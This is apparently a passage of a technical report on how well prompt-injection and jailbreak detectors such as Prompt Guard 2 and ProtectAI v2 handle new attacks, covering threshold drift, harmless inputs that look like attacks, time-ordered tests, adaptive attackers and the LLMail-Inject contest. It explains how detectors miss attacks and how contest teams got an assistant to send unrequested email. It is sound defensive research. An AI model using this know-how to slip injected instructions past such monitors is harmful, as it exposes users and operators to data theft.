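Biswas tested ProtectAI v2 and both sizes of Prompt Guard 2 to see how a fixed threshold performs when the inputs change. For each model, he set the threshold so that 1% of 399 benign prompts from one public dataset would score above it, then kept it fixed. Only four prompts score above such a threshold, so its exact position depends partly on chance.

He describes the test as covering five shifts, but one is the dataset that supplied the thresholds and another contains no attacks. Two of the others use short emails and tables with an instruction added at the end, which inserts a scam or misinformation in one set and changes how the model answers in the other, for example by making it translate its reply. Each cell in the table gives the share of attacks missed, followed by the share of benign inputs flagged.

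| Test data | ProtectAI v2 | Prompt Guard 2, 86M | Prompt Guard 2, 22M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompts, used to set the threshold | 55% / 1% | 53% / 1% | 84% / 1% |
| Documents, harmful content injected | 65% / 40% | 22% / 15% | 90% / 3% |
| Documents, answer-changing instruction injected | 69% / 40% | 69% / 15% | 97% / 3% |
| Jailbreaks | 14% / 1% | 1% / 17% | 8% / 20% |
| Benign prompts containing typical attack words | no attacks / 46% | no attacks / 19% | no attacks / 13% |

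The miss rate ranges from 1% to 97%, and the false-positive rate, which was supposed to be 1%, reaches 46%. A maker's promise of "1% false positives" applies to the data used to set the threshold and may not hold on other data.

ProtectAI v2 flagged 35% of the documents with injected harmful content and 40% of the clean documents. Its AUC on this test was 0.44, worse than the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

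The larger Prompt Guard 2 caught 78% of the same attacks, but it flagged 15% of clean documents. When Biswas reset its threshold to flag only 1% of those documents, the miss rate rose from 22% to 68% for these attacks and from 69% to 96% for the answer-changing instructions. ProtectAI v2 missed at least 98% of both kinds after the same adjustment. An operator can't solve this by moving the threshold, because too many clean documents score as high as the attacks.

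A badly placed threshold can also make a detector look worse than it is. Biswas tested a general-purpose model, Qwen2.5-7B, as a judge. At its frozen threshold, it missed about 80% of the answer-changing instructions. Its AUC for them was 0.91, so it ranked them fairly well, but it flagged only 0.1% of clean documents, so the threshold was stricter than intended for these documents. Lowering the threshold would probably have helped, although an AUC of 0.91 doesn't guarantee high recall at a 1% false-positive rate.

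### Misses with a near-zero score

An operator might hope that a detector would at least be unsure about the new attacks it misses. It could then let low-scoring inputs through, block high-scoring ones and send the middle to a person. Biswas tests this hope with a measure he calls severity. If pᵢ is the score of attack i, t the threshold and M the set of missed attacks, which are those with pᵢ < t, then

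S = (1 / |M|) · Σ (1 − pᵢ), summed over the attacks in M.

If a detector misses three attacks with scores of 0.001, 0.002 and 0.003, S is 0.998. If the threshold is 0.5 and the missed attacks all score 0.4, S is 0.6. A value near 1 means the detector scored the missed attacks as almost certainly benign.

Severity (S) was between 0.99 and 1.00 for all three products on every test with at least ten misses. These high values are partly a result of the low thresholds, which were between 0.004 and 0.028. A missed attack must score below the threshold (t), so S is always greater than 1 − t. The larger Prompt Guard 2 had a threshold of 0.004, so its S had to exceed 0.996, and the measured value was 0.998. Biswas acknowledges this and adds that the missed attacks had average scores of roughly 0.001 to 0.007, 2 to 30 times below the relevant threshold.

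The average score of all attacks, caught and missed, is stronger evidence because the threshold doesn't affect it. Biswas reports this average indirectly, as a calibration error. A detector is well calibrated if its scores match observed frequencies, so that about 20% of the inputs scored at 0.2 turn out to be attacks. To measure the error, a researcher sorts the inputs into bins by score and computes

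pooled error = Σ (n_b / N) · |average score in bin b − share of attacks in bin b|,

where n_b is the number of inputs in bin b and N is the total. For the larger Prompt Guard 2 on documents with injected harmful content, the pooled error was 0.062, which would normally count as good. On the attacks alone the error was 0.907. In that calculation the share of attacks in every bin is 1, so the error is simply 1 minus the average score, and the 60 attacks therefore had an average score of 0.093.

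Both figures can be correct because the test had 778 benign documents and only 60 attacks. If a useless detector gave all 838 documents a score of 0.01, they would all fall into one bin, with an average score of 0.01 and an attack share of 60 / 838 = 0.072. The detector's pooled error would be the difference, 0.062, the same as Prompt Guard 2's, but its error on the attacks alone would be 0.99. The pooled error is small only because attacks are rare, and it can shrink further as they become rarer. Biswas proves that m confidently missed attacks among N inputs can add at most m / N to the pooled error, so 60 such misses among 60,000 inputs could add no more than 0.001.

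The 0.907 measures how far Prompt Guard 2's scores on attacks fall below 1 on average, and it isn't evidence of poor calibration in the usual sense. A detector that scored every document at 0.072, the share that are attacks, would be perfectly calibrated, with a pooled error of zero, but its error on the attacks alone would be 0.928. Operators still need to know how low the attack scores are. Those scores average 0.093, so at most 19% of the attacks can have scored 0.5 or more. At a threshold of 0.5, a common default, Prompt Guard 2 would have missed at least 81% of them.

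Sending uncertain cases to a person would not recover these attacks, because their scores are close to zero. Biswas gave all 210 documents with injections to two small open models and asked for a summary, with no other defence in place. The injections worked about 40% of the time, and the ones the detectors missed worked about as often as the ones they caught. The larger Prompt Guard 2 had let through 60% of the attacks that succeeded against the larger model. All 210 documents are short and come from one collection, so the exact rates may not apply to a company's email. But the results show that a low score is weak evidence of safety when the type of input is new.

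### Harmless inputs that resemble attacks

Detectors can be equally confident about false alarms. A hard benign input is a harmless text that shares vocabulary or structure with attacks, such as a memo warning staff about prompt injection. Shire and Kim collected 1,472 of these. They wrote 600 and took the other 872 from three public collections of chats and instructions, selecting by topic rather than by whether any detector had flagged them. Two people independently judged whether each text in a sample of 200 was benign, and they disagreed on only one.

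Their best detector, a fine-tuned DeBERTa language model, flagged 1.2% of ordinary benign inputs, but 31.4% of the 872 externally sourced ones and 48.1% of those written for the test. Even a simple word-based detector gave a score of 0.85 to a request for help writing instructions that resist role-hijacking.

Shire and Kim then tried every threshold, but for none of their three trained detectors did any threshold give both an F1 score of at least 0.95 on ordinary test data and a false-positive rate of at most 10% on the external hard benign inputs. With the F1 score kept at 0.95 or above, the lowest average false-positive rates were 22.6%, 24.1% and 27.7%. In one training run of the DeBERTa detector, 32% of all the hard benign inputs scored 0.9 or higher, so a threshold high enough to let them through would also have let through many attacks.

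Released products had different trade-offs at their default threshold of 0.5. ProtectAI v2 flagged only 8.3% of the external set, but its F1 score on ordinary data was 0.90, below the target. Prompt Guard 2 flagged 10.2% of the external set and caught 37% of the ordinary attacks.

Shire and Kim say that these percentages, which come from a stress test, do not estimate the false-positive rate in everyday traffic. If 1% of a company's benign inputs were like the external set and the rest were ordinary, the DeBERTa detector's overall false-positive rate would rise only from 1.2% to about 1.5%. But the detector would still block nearly a third of that 1%, most of which would probably come from security staff.

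To reduce false positives, Shire and Kim retrained the DeBERTa detector with 419 additional hard benign examples that resembled the ones they had written. Its false-positive rate fell from 48.1% to 0.1% on the written test set but hardly changed on the external set, from 31.4% to 31.0%. Varying the number of added examples between 100 and 419 made no consistent difference. The detector had learned to pass one style of harmless text, much as a detector can learn to recognize one family of attacks. Shire and Kim did not test whether adding examples from the external sources would work better.

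Unfamiliar sources of benign text contributed to the false alarms. The detector flagged 37% of the external inputs from a chat collection absent from its training data, compared with 18% and 5% of those from two collections that had supplied paraphrased training examples. The form of the text mattered more. The detector wrongly flagged 59% of benign prompts phrased as instructions to play a role or run something, compared with 25% of the others. In a separate test on specialised subjects, the simple word-based detector flagged 25% of harmless legal texts but none of the medical ones. A company that measured false alarms on medical documents would learn little about how the same tool would treat its contracts.

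Akinrele and Gowda tested detectors on a standard set of 1,993 attacks and 1,993 benign inputs, and on a hard set of 339 attacks and 339 benign prompts seeded with words typical of attacks. At a false-positive rate of 5%, ProtectAI v2 caught 33% of the attacks in the standard set, slightly more than any detector the researchers had trained. In the hard set, it caught 0.3% at the same rate and none at a rate of 1%. These figures appear to use thresholds chosen from each test set's own results, so a threshold fixed in advance could have done worse. The two sets also contain different attacks, so the benign inputs may not explain the whole drop in detection.

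Akinrele and Gowda also gave a word-frequency classifier extra features that recorded explicit attack phrases, such as demands to disregard rules. This improved its average performance on data like its training set. On the hard set, however, recall at a 1% false-positive rate fell from 23% to 1%, presumably because the harmless prompts contained the same phrases.

Detectors that check an input's effect on a model's behaviour or attention don't depend on such phrases, but they can still flag unfamiliar benign inputs. *PIShield* (2025) reports extremely high false-positive rates for DataSentinel, Attention Tracker and TaskTracker on two collections of long harmless documents. Its own detector had a low rate on the same documents, but the paper was written to promote that detector, so an independent test would be more convincing.

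### What a claim must report about benign inputs

A maker who claims that a tool detects unseen attacks should report recall and the false-positive rate for the same version at the same frozen threshold. The maker should also break down the false-positive rate by type of benign input, because different types reveal different faults.

| Benign inputs in the test | What a high false-positive rate would indicate |
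|---|---|
| Ordinary traffic of the kind the operator expects | The tool costs too much to run at this threshold |
| Hard benign inputs | The tool reacts to vocabulary or phrasing typical of attacks |
| Benign inputs from sources, languages or formats absent from training and threshold-setting | The tool reacts to unfamiliarity |

The new benign inputs should be new in the same way as the attacks. If the unseen attacks arrive in Portuguese emails, the test also needs harmless Portuguese emails. Suppose two tools each catch 90% of the Portuguese injections and flag 1% of ordinary English emails, but one flags 2% of the harmless Portuguese emails and the other flags 85%. Only the first has shown that it can distinguish new attacks from harmless new emails, but a test without the harmless Portuguese emails would give both tools the same results.

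The number of benign inputs limits how low a false-positive rate a test can support. By the same calculation as for held-out families, a detector that raises no false alarms on n independent benign inputs has a 95% upper bound of about 3 / n on its false-positive rate. Having no false alarms on the 339 hard benign prompts would therefore still leave a rate of up to 0.9% possible. A maker needs about 3,000 benign inputs with no false alarms to support a claim of 0.1%, and about 30,000 to support 0.01%. It needs that many for each kind of benign input the claim covers, so 30,000 English emails would not establish the rate for Portuguese ones.

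## Tests on attacks that appeared after the detector was built

In a time-ordered test, the tester freezes the detector on a date and scores it only on attacks that appeared later. Attackers determine what is new in this test, whereas a held-out family is new to the detector only because a researcher removed it from the training data. The tester therefore doesn't have to decide where one attack family ends and another begins.

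### Freezing the detector on a date

The training examples, the threshold and any choice between versions of the detector must all use data from before the freeze date. For month k after that date,

recall(k) = (attacks first seen in month k that the frozen detector flags) / (all attacks first seen in month k).

The benign inputs should come from the same month as the attacks, because ordinary traffic changes too. *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection* (2026) warns that random splits mix future behaviour into the training data. It also warns that choosing a threshold or model version using data from the test period tunes the detector to that period.

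A tester with several waves of attacks can repeat the test, each time building the detector only on data from before the wave it is tested on. *Recording-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal OT Intrusion Detection* (2026), which concerns attacks on industrial equipment, builds a detector on the first attack campaign and tests it on the second, then builds one on the first two and tests it on the third.

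Publication dates can mislead, because a detector's maker may have collected an attack before anyone published it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes the same problem in tests of programming models, whose providers may have private access to material before it becomes public. It also notes that later models can train on a test once it is released. A collection of attacks from 2026 is therefore a time-ordered test only if both the detector and its underlying language model were built before then.

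### Lessons from malware and network intrusion

In 1998 and 1999, the US defence research agency DARPA sponsored evaluations of intrusion detectors in which the test data included attacks absent from the training data. The organisers generated the traffic and launched the attacks themselves, so the attacks did not come from real intruders. John McHugh later objected that nobody had shown that the artificial background traffic resembled real traffic, which made the false-alarm rates hard to interpret.

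Antivirus laboratories developed the retrospective test, in which they switch off a product's updates and then give it malware collected afterwards. This is stricter than AV-TEST's "0-day" test, which leaves updates on. Bilge and Dumitras instead searched old download records for attacks that had gone unnoticed.

The clearest measurement of how time order affects a detector's results comes from Android malware. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) re-ran two published classifiers on 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malicious, under different arrangements of the training and test dates. The table gives the classifiers' F1 scores.

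| Arrangement | DREBIN | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|
| All three years shuffled together | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Training on later apps, testing on earlier ones | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Malware in date order, benign apps from other periods | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Training on 2014, testing on 2015 and 2016 | 0.58 | 0.32 |

Shuffling inflates the scores because malware comes in families of close variants. A random split usually puts at least one member of every family into the training data, but classifiers in real use must also classify families that appeared after training.

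The third row shows a subtler error. When malicious and benign apps come from different periods, a classifier can learn to recognise the period, for instance from programming functions that only newer versions of Android offer. The same error can occur with prompt injection datasets, since a developer may combine last year's attacks with office emails that are decades old. If a test puts only the attacks in date order, the detector could still use age to tell them from the emails.

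An F1 score doesn't separate missed malware from false alarms, and the drop reflects both new malware families and gradual changes in old ones. The extended version of the study, *TESSERACT* (2024), reports that classifiers can remain inconsistent over time even when researchers retrain them regularly.

### Ten months of jailbreaks

The most detailed time-ordered test of attacks on language models uses jailbreaks. For *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME* (2025), Piet, Chow and colleagues assembled about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 benign prompts from February to December 2023. The benign prompts come from WildChat, a log of real chatbot conversations. About 900 of the jailbreaks come from forums and prompt-sharing sites, and the researchers checked these by hand because the original labels were unreliable.

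The other 3,000 are a simulation of what users might have sent. They come from JailbreakChat, a website that listed jailbreak templates, to which a user adds a harmful question. Visitors voted on which templates worked. Piet and colleagues took 188 archived copies of the site, extracted 76 templates and drew ten jailbreaks for each day. They assumed that novices choose templates in proportion to net votes, v, while experienced users choose in proportion to the speed at which votes are rising, v′. Each kind of user accounts for half the draws on average, so the chance of drawing template i is

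½ · vᵢ / Σv + ½ · v′ᵢ / Σv′,

with negative values counted as zero. Suppose three templates have 600, 300 and 100 votes and are gaining 1, 0 and 9 votes a day. Their chances are 35%, 15% and 50%, so the least popular template makes up half of that day's sample because it is rising fastest.

The simulation adds each template on the day it received the most net votes, not the day somebody posted it, so some "new" jailbreaks had already been public for a while.

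The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, on the first month of labelled data and then left it unchanged. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the following nine months. Meta's first Prompt Guard, which was not trained on this dataset, missed 13.1% of attacks across the whole dataset, even at a looser false-positive rate of 1%.

The rise to 5.5% is evidence of ageing, but it may reflect very few techniques. The 3,000 simulated prompts were drawn from 76 templates, two of which never came up. The other 74 were each used about 40 times on average, with different questions. A month has roughly 300 of these prompts, and 5.5% of 300 is about 17, so a single unfamiliar template drawn 17 times could account for the rise.

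The dataset may also make detectors seem to age more slowly than they do. Piet and colleagues gave almost every jailbreak a harmful question, chosen at random from the same pool throughout the ten months. Most of the benign prompts are ordinary conversation. A detector could therefore keep some of its recall on new jailbreak templates by recognising harmful questions, a clue that injected instructions often lack.

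### Retraining a detector on its own labels

Piet and colleagues also tested whether the detector could be kept up to date by training it on its own labels. Each week, the existing version labeled that week's prompts as attacks or benign. The researchers added the labeled prompts to the training data, without checking the labels after the first month, and trained a new version to use the following week.

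| Detector | Recall at 1% false positives | Recall at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen after the first month | 98.0% | 95.8% |
| Retrained weekly on human labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Retrained weekly on its own labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |

The frozen detector's figures have a margin of plus or minus two percentage points across ten training runs, so the gain from retraining is clear at the stricter false-positive rate but not at the looser one.

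Self-labelling works when attacks change in small steps. Suppose attackers add a new opening paragraph to a jailbreak that claims special permissions. The detector still recognises the rest, labels the prompt as an attack, and learns the new opening. When attackers later change the rest, the detector may still recognise the attack by that opening.

This chain breaks if attacks change suddenly. If a new attack scores close to zero, as many missed injections did in *Confidently Wrong*, the detector labels it benign and the next version trains on that label. Weekly retraining could then make the detector worse at finding that family of attacks.

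Self-labelling was fragile even on this dataset, where change was gradual. When the researchers started from one week of human labels instead of a month, recall at a 1% false-positive rate was 97.5% with self-labelling and 98.0% with no retraining. When they also retrained only every two months, recall at a 0.3% false-positive rate was 95.5%, the same as with no retraining. TinyLlama, a model about a third the size, reached 99.7% with human labels but only 94.6% with its own. Recall with human labels was at least 99.6% in every version of the test, so the quality of the models' own labels limited recall in the weaker versions.

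### Testing what a prompt does to a model

Self-labelling depends on recognising something familiar, so Piet and colleagues built a second, three-stage system called active monitoring, which examines a prompt's effect.

1. The protected model answers the prompt, and a moderation tool checks the answer. The system examines the prompt further only if the answer is harmful.
2. Another language model separates the suspected jailbreak from the harmful question inside it and replaces the question with a blank.
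3. The system fills the blank with ten other harmful questions, each about a different kind of harm, and puts the results to a small model. If the answers contain at least five different kinds of harm, it reports a jailbreak.

The ten questions cover different harms because a model sometimes ignores the replacement and answers the original request again. It might then give ten harmful answers on the same subject, which would count as one. A reusable jailbreak should produce answers on many subjects.

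At a false-positive rate of 1%, active monitoring detected 95.9% of the collected jailbreaks that had produced a harmful answer and 81.5% of all attempts, which was worse than the self-labelling detector. It did better than that detector on GCG and AutoDAN prompts that had produced a harmful answer. GCG and AutoDAN use automated search to produce adversarial text, and neither appears in the dataset.

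| Attack absent from the dataset | Self-labelling detector | Active monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | 10% | 51% |
| GCG | 14% | 79% |

This comparison supports the idea that a detector generalises better if it looks for an attack's effect. However, the test holds out attack families but is not time-ordered, because researchers published both attack methods in 2023, within the period the dataset covers. The 2,800 test prompts come from only these two methods, so they provide little evidence of how either detector would perform on other new families.

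Active monitoring can't block the first successful attack because it starts from the model's harmful answer. Its makers suggest using it to find new jailbreaks, which analysts can then add to the ordinary detector's training data. This could help substantially, because active monitoring found 75% of the attacks that the self-labelling detector missed and that had produced harmful answers.

Applying it to prompt injection would require a different test of success. A moderation tool would never flag the caterer's remark about the weather or a request to forward an invoice. A monitor might instead replace the suspected instruction with another and check whether a model obeys. But an assistant is supposed to follow some instructions, so the monitor would also have to know which ones the user wanted. Piet and colleagues assume that a prompt's correct label never changes, but for injections the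 label can depend on where the text came from.

The study also covers only attacks that fit in a single message, were written by hand, and work with many harmful questions. It assumes that attackers don't know about the detector or don't adapt to it.

### Why slow ageing says little about new families

The self-labelling detector caught nearly all later jailbreaks but only 10% to 14% of the successful attacks from two absent families. Both results can be true because most later attacks resemble earlier ones. If ν is the share of later attacks that belong to new families, then

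recall on later attacks = (1 − ν) · (recall on old families) + ν · (recall on new families).

Suppose 2% of later attacks come from new families, and a frozen detector catches 99% of attacks from old families but only 10% of those from new ones. Its overall recall is 0.98 × 99% + 0.02 × 10% = 97.2%. A buyer would see recall fall by less than two points, even though the detector misses 90% of attacks from new families, which are the attacks the unseen-family claim is about.

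The frozen jailbreak detector's drop in recall from 99.8% to 94.5% has the same range of possible explanations. If recall on old attack families stayed at 99.8%, the drop could mean that new families made up about 6% of later attacks and the detector caught 10% of those, or that they made up about 54% and it caught 90%. We can't tell from the overall figure which is closer to the truth.

*Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) separates the two effects for network intrusion detection. One test trained detectors on the earliest 70% of each attack family's traffic and evaluated them on the latest 30%. Another evaluated detectors on an attack family left out of training.

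| Detector | Recall, later traffic from known families | Average recall, family left out |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 99.5% | 69.6% |
| XGBoost | 99.8% | 37.2% |
| Neural network (1D-CNN) | 96.2% | 18.2% |

All three detectors had false-positive rates between 1.4% and 1.6% in the date-ordered test. The detector with the best recall on later traffic missed almost two-thirds of the attacks from families absent from its training data, so doing well on one test did not mean doing well on the other. The later traffic came from the same recordings as the earlier traffic, which probably made that test easier than one using traffic collected several months later. Network records also differ greatly from language, so the sizes of these gaps don't apply to prompt injection, though the reason for them does.

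A time-ordered test can support the unseen-family claim if someone sorts the later attacks into variants and new families and reports recall on each group. Sorting them requires a judgement about family boundaries, which the design seemed to avoid, but the attacks still come from outside the laboratory.

An operator may also want to know that the mix of attacks has changed before anyone has sorted them. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) describes a monitor that measures how typical each incoming attack is of every known source. It signals when a stream of attacks has probably gained an unfamiliar source, but it doesn't judge whether a particular prompt is a jailbreak. The monitor has to allow for repeated checking, because running a separate test each day with a 5% false-alarm rate would give a 79% chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days (1 − 0.95³⁰ = 0.79).

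### A frozen guardrail in service

Sangfor, a Chinese security company, deployed a new version of its guardrail on March 30, 2026. The guardrail screens for jailbreaks and harmful content, not specifically for prompt injection. In *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026) selected six threats that got past it between April and June, and built test sets from real traffic with some added benign cases. The unchanged March version had F1 scores of 58% to 84% on three jailbreak techniques and 22% to 61% on three harmful topics that its training had not covered, compared with 77% to 94% on six general benchmarks.

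The paper gives full error rates for two of the threats.

| Threat | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for help with gambling | 42.6% | 17.8% |
| Role-play jailbreaks | 97.4% | 66.9% |

The guardrail's high recall on role-play attacks is weak evidence that it can detect them, because it also flagged two-thirds of the harmless role-play prompts. This suggests that it was reacting to the role-play format.

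These scores don't show how often the guardrail fails on new threats in general, because the company chose threats that had evaded it and so excluded new techniques it already handled. An attack that appears after a detector was built also doesn't necessarily use a new technique. Role play, the largest family that Hawkins and colleagues held out in 2025, is one of the oldest kinds of jailbreak.

Ming and colleagues' main result is that an automated process, with about two hours of human work, produced a retrained guardrail within 16 to 24 hours of a confirmed threat. F1 on the role-play set rose to 98%. Quick retraining limits the damage from a new attack but doesn't make the original detector any better at recognising one. The study also compared a rival, AdaptiveGuard, which retrains when inputs look unfamiliar. Two kinds of misinformation never triggered it because the text looked ordinary,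 a weakness shared by every detector that relies on unfamiliarity.

### Prompt injections with dates

As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a test that freezes a prompt injection detector on a date and reports its recall on injections first seen after that date. *COPA* (2026) describes "evolving" attacks, but these are known variants that the researchers put in sequence, and the paper trains the protected model rather than a separate detector. Shire and Kim test detectors on a fixed set of six attack strategies.

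The data for a time-ordered test now exist. For *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected injections from web pages that a working browser agent read between September 2025 and September 2026. They kept each injection's text, rewrote the surrounding page to protect privacy, and made a clean copy of the page for comparison. Their reported detection results combine the whole period, but every injection from the live web has a date.

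They also counted the combinations of attack type, position on the page and goal that appeared for the first time in each quarter.

| Period | Distinct injections | New combinations |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 1,573 | 202 |
| October to December 2025 | 13,500 | 279 |
| January to March 2026 | 4,281 | 42 |
| April to June 2026 | 7,437 | 72 |
| July to September 21, 2026 | 3,761 | 19 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that attacks keep diversifying and that a benchmark fixed at one date would miss later attacks. However, the 133 new combinations in 2026 are weak evidence of new techniques, because a familiar type of attack counts as a new combination if it moves from a forum post to a page footer.

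Previously unseen combinations would keep appearing even if attackers changed nothing, because some combinations are rare. A combination that makes up 1 in 10,000 injections has a 22% chance of being absent from the first 15,073, collected in 2025, and would then look new when it appeared. The changing mix of injection types is better evidence of drift. Role manipulation grew from 21.4% of distinct injections in late 2025 to 34.8% in the third quarter of 2026.

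A tester could freeze a detector at the end of 2025, run it on the 15,479 injections from 2026, and report recall separately for the new combinations. The detector's underlying language model would also need training data that ends before 2026. Chen and colleagues built their detectors on Qwen3.5, released in February 2026, so its training data might include some of the pages from the first weeks of the test.

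The collection method creates a bias whatever date is chosen. A page became a candidate only if an existing classifier flagged it or it matched one of 25 text patterns. Three language models then voted twice each, and the page was kept if at least four of the six votes were for an injection. Attacks that both the classifier and the patterns missed never entered the collection, so recall on the 2026 injections would probably overstate recall on new families. Storing a random sample of the unflagged pages would let researchers search them again once they know of new techniques, much as Bilge and Dumitras did with old downloads.

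## Evidence from live opponents and systems in use

A time-ordered test uses attacks that people wrote after the detector was built, but most of those people had probably never tried to get past it. An adaptive attacker tries to get past the detector, using its response to each attempt to revise the next one.

### Why past attacks don't predict adaptive ones

A static test runs a detector on a fixed set of attacks. The argument that such a test can't measure protection against adaptive attackers has two premises and a conclusion:

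1. A static test measures recall on a sample of past attacks.
2. Adaptive attackers choose their inputs by how the detector responds.
3. Recall on the sample therefore puts no limit on how often adaptive attackers succeed.

Suppose a detector catches 9,900 of 10,000 past attacks, so its recall is 99%. An attacker who finds one of the 100 missed attacks can send it to every company that uses the detector, and recall against that attacker is zero. The attacker's success depends on whether any working attack gets through and how long it takes to find, which recall doesn't measure.

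An attacker who learns nothing from failure can still succeed by persisting. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of succeeding, 100 attempts would give a 63% chance of at least one success, and 300 would give 95%. Willison calls a filter that catches 99% of attacks "effectively worthless" because a single successful data theft is enough. That is an overstatement if the operator watches the alerts, since 99 blocked attempts are a good reason to investigate the sender.

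The second premise depends on attackers getting feedback. Someone who hides an instruction in an email may never learn whether a detector flagged it or the model ignored it. But anyone can download Prompt Guard 2 and test attacks against it in private, as malware writers check their files against antivirus products before releasing them.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025). Reported attack success rates had been near zero for most of these defences, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. Some of the 12 aren't detectors, and the researchers deliberately allowed the attackers ample computing power. The result is therefore better as evidence that static tests mislead than as an estimate of how often ordinary criminals would succeed.

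### Do most attackers adapt?

Many real attackers may not go to this trouble. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses and two databases of internet-connected servers for instructions aimed at AI systems. They confirmed 15,387 injections and grouped those with mostly the same words into 363 templates, 54 of which accounted for 95% of the injections.

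However, the search looked for 3,963 known phrases and variants of them, so it couldn't find an injection in entirely new wording. The results show that people who use familiar phrases copy them heavily, but not what share of all injections use familiar phrases. Many of the writers also weren't attackers in the usual sense. In the main web archive, site operators had placed about 81% of the injections on their own sites, often to deter automated data collection. Only 13 of the 15,387 injections were attempts to extract data.

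Google also scanned an archive of the public web and found that injections showed limited sophistication, and most resembled experiments or pranks. Detections in its malicious category rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google warns that these findings may be incomplete. The scan began with known injection patterns, according to SecurityWeek's *Malicious AI Prompt Injection Attacks Increasing, but Sophistication Still Low*, so it too could miss injections that don't match those patterns.

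The objection is probably right about most of today's injections, and a static test helps predict how well a detector will stop them. But such a test doesn't support the claim that a detector catches unseen families. If attackers reuse known text, a buyer needs a tool that recognises it. Catching new families matters only against people who invent them, and those people are the most likely to adapt.

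### Detection is nearly as hard as classification

Researchers had a similar debate about adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels them. Classifiers were hard to protect, so many researchers tried to detect the altered images instead. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that detecting these images isn't much easier than classifying them correctly.

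In this setting a detector either labels a picture or rejects it. It is robust on a picture x, up to distance ε, if it labels x correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every version of x within that distance. Tramèr shows how to turn such a detector into a classifier that never has to reject anything and is robust up to ε/2:

1. The attacker changes x into x̂, which is at most ε/2 away. If the detector labels x̂, the classifier uses that label, which must be correct.
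2. If the detector rejects x̂, the classifier searches all pictures within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts. At least one exists, because x is that close and the detector accepts it.
3. Any picture it finds is within ε/2 + ε/2 = ε of x, so the detector's label for that picture is also the correct label for x.

The search takes far too much computation for practical use, but the theorem can be used to check whether a detector's claimed results are plausible. Tramèr applied it to 14 published detectors and found that the results for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any known. One detector's reported accuracy was 75% against changes of up to 2.9 units, which implied a classifier with 75% accuracy against changes of up to 1.45 units. The best existing classifier reached 30% at that size. Tramèr attributes such claims mainly to researchers testing their detectors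 on fixed attacks and concluding that the detectors would resist every attack.

The theorem doesn't apply directly to prompt injection, because it requires a measure of distance and assumes that small changes leave the correct label unchanged. In text, adding "don't" can reverse an instruction, and an injection needn't be a small change to a harmless message.

A detector that caught every injection with almost no false alarms would let developers protect any assistant by deleting whatever the detector flagged. That would largely solve the problem of separating instructions from data, which David C thinks may never have a complete solution. A claim to have built such a detector should therefore be accepted only if the detector withstands attackers who know how it works.

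### A contest as a measurement

LLMail-Inject, a public contest that Microsoft organised with academic partners, tested defences against live attackers. Contestants wrote emails to a simulated user whose AI assistant read the mailbox, and tried to make the assistant send an email that the user hadn't requested. The contest had 40 levels, one for each combination of four mailbox scenarios, five defence settings and two language models.

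Three of the defence settings each used a detector: a Microsoft text classifier, an LLM judge, and TaskTracker, a probe that compares a model's activations before and after it reads the emails. A fourth, spotlighting, marked the untrusted text and told the model not to follow instructions in it. The fifth combined all the defences.

Microsoft's rules allowed teams of up to five people and one entry a minute per team. Contestants knew in general how each defence worked. After each entry they learned whether the email had reached the model, whether it had escaped detection and whether the assistant had tried to send an email, but they couldn't read the assistant's reply. A team's score for a level was

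max(30,000, 40,000 · 0.95ⁱ) · 0.85ˢ,

where i is the number of teams that solved the level earlier and s is the total number that solved it. A team that was alone in solving a level earned 34,000 points. If ten teams solved it, the fastest earned only about 7,900. The formula therefore encouraged teams to work on the hardest defences, and the four best shared $10,000.

*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) reports 370,724 entries from 621 registered participants between December 2024 and February 2025. A second phase in March and April, with stronger defences, attracted another 218 people and 90,916 entries. The two phases produced 208,095 unique attack texts. The organisers recorded the detector's verdict separately from the assistant's action, so they could count attacks that would have worked and that the detector missed.

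Fewer than 1% of the first-phase entries succeeded completely, but results counted by team were very different. The table's success rates are for the scenario in which teams had to steal a figure from another email, with GPT-4o-mini as the assistant's model. Its attempt counts are averages over all four scenarios and include only teams that eventually succeeded.

| Defence | Share of teams that succeeded | Average attempts before first success |
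|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 60% | 89 |
| TaskTracker | 44% | 159 |
| LLM judge | 32% | 506 |
| All defences combined | 17% | not reported |

A defence can therefore stop more than 99% of attempts and still fail against most of the teams that keep trying. The attempt counts varied widely between teams. They also leave out teams that gave up, so they understate how hard the defences were to beat. The judge's lead over the classifier still helps an operator, because an attacker who needs hundreds of tries is easier to notice.

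Adaptive attackers sometimes fail. During the five-week second phase, no entry beat all the defences combined when the assistant ran on GPT-4o-mini. The organisers had aimed to keep each detector's false-positive rate below 5%. That limit is loose for a busy mailbox, and the combined defences could have a higher rate.

Abdelnabi and colleagues later reran the detectors on every attack that had made the assistant call its email tool. Comparing the contest's two phases comes close to a time-ordered test, although the attacks are contest entries and not from real traffic. The original text classifier caught 60.4% of the first-phase attacks but 42.5% of the second-phase ones. The judge's recall fell only from 99.4% to 96.5%, and the original TaskTracker's rose from 76.1% to 89.6%. Attacks that evolve to get past one kind of detector can evidently become easier for another kind to catch.

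### What the contest reveals about new families

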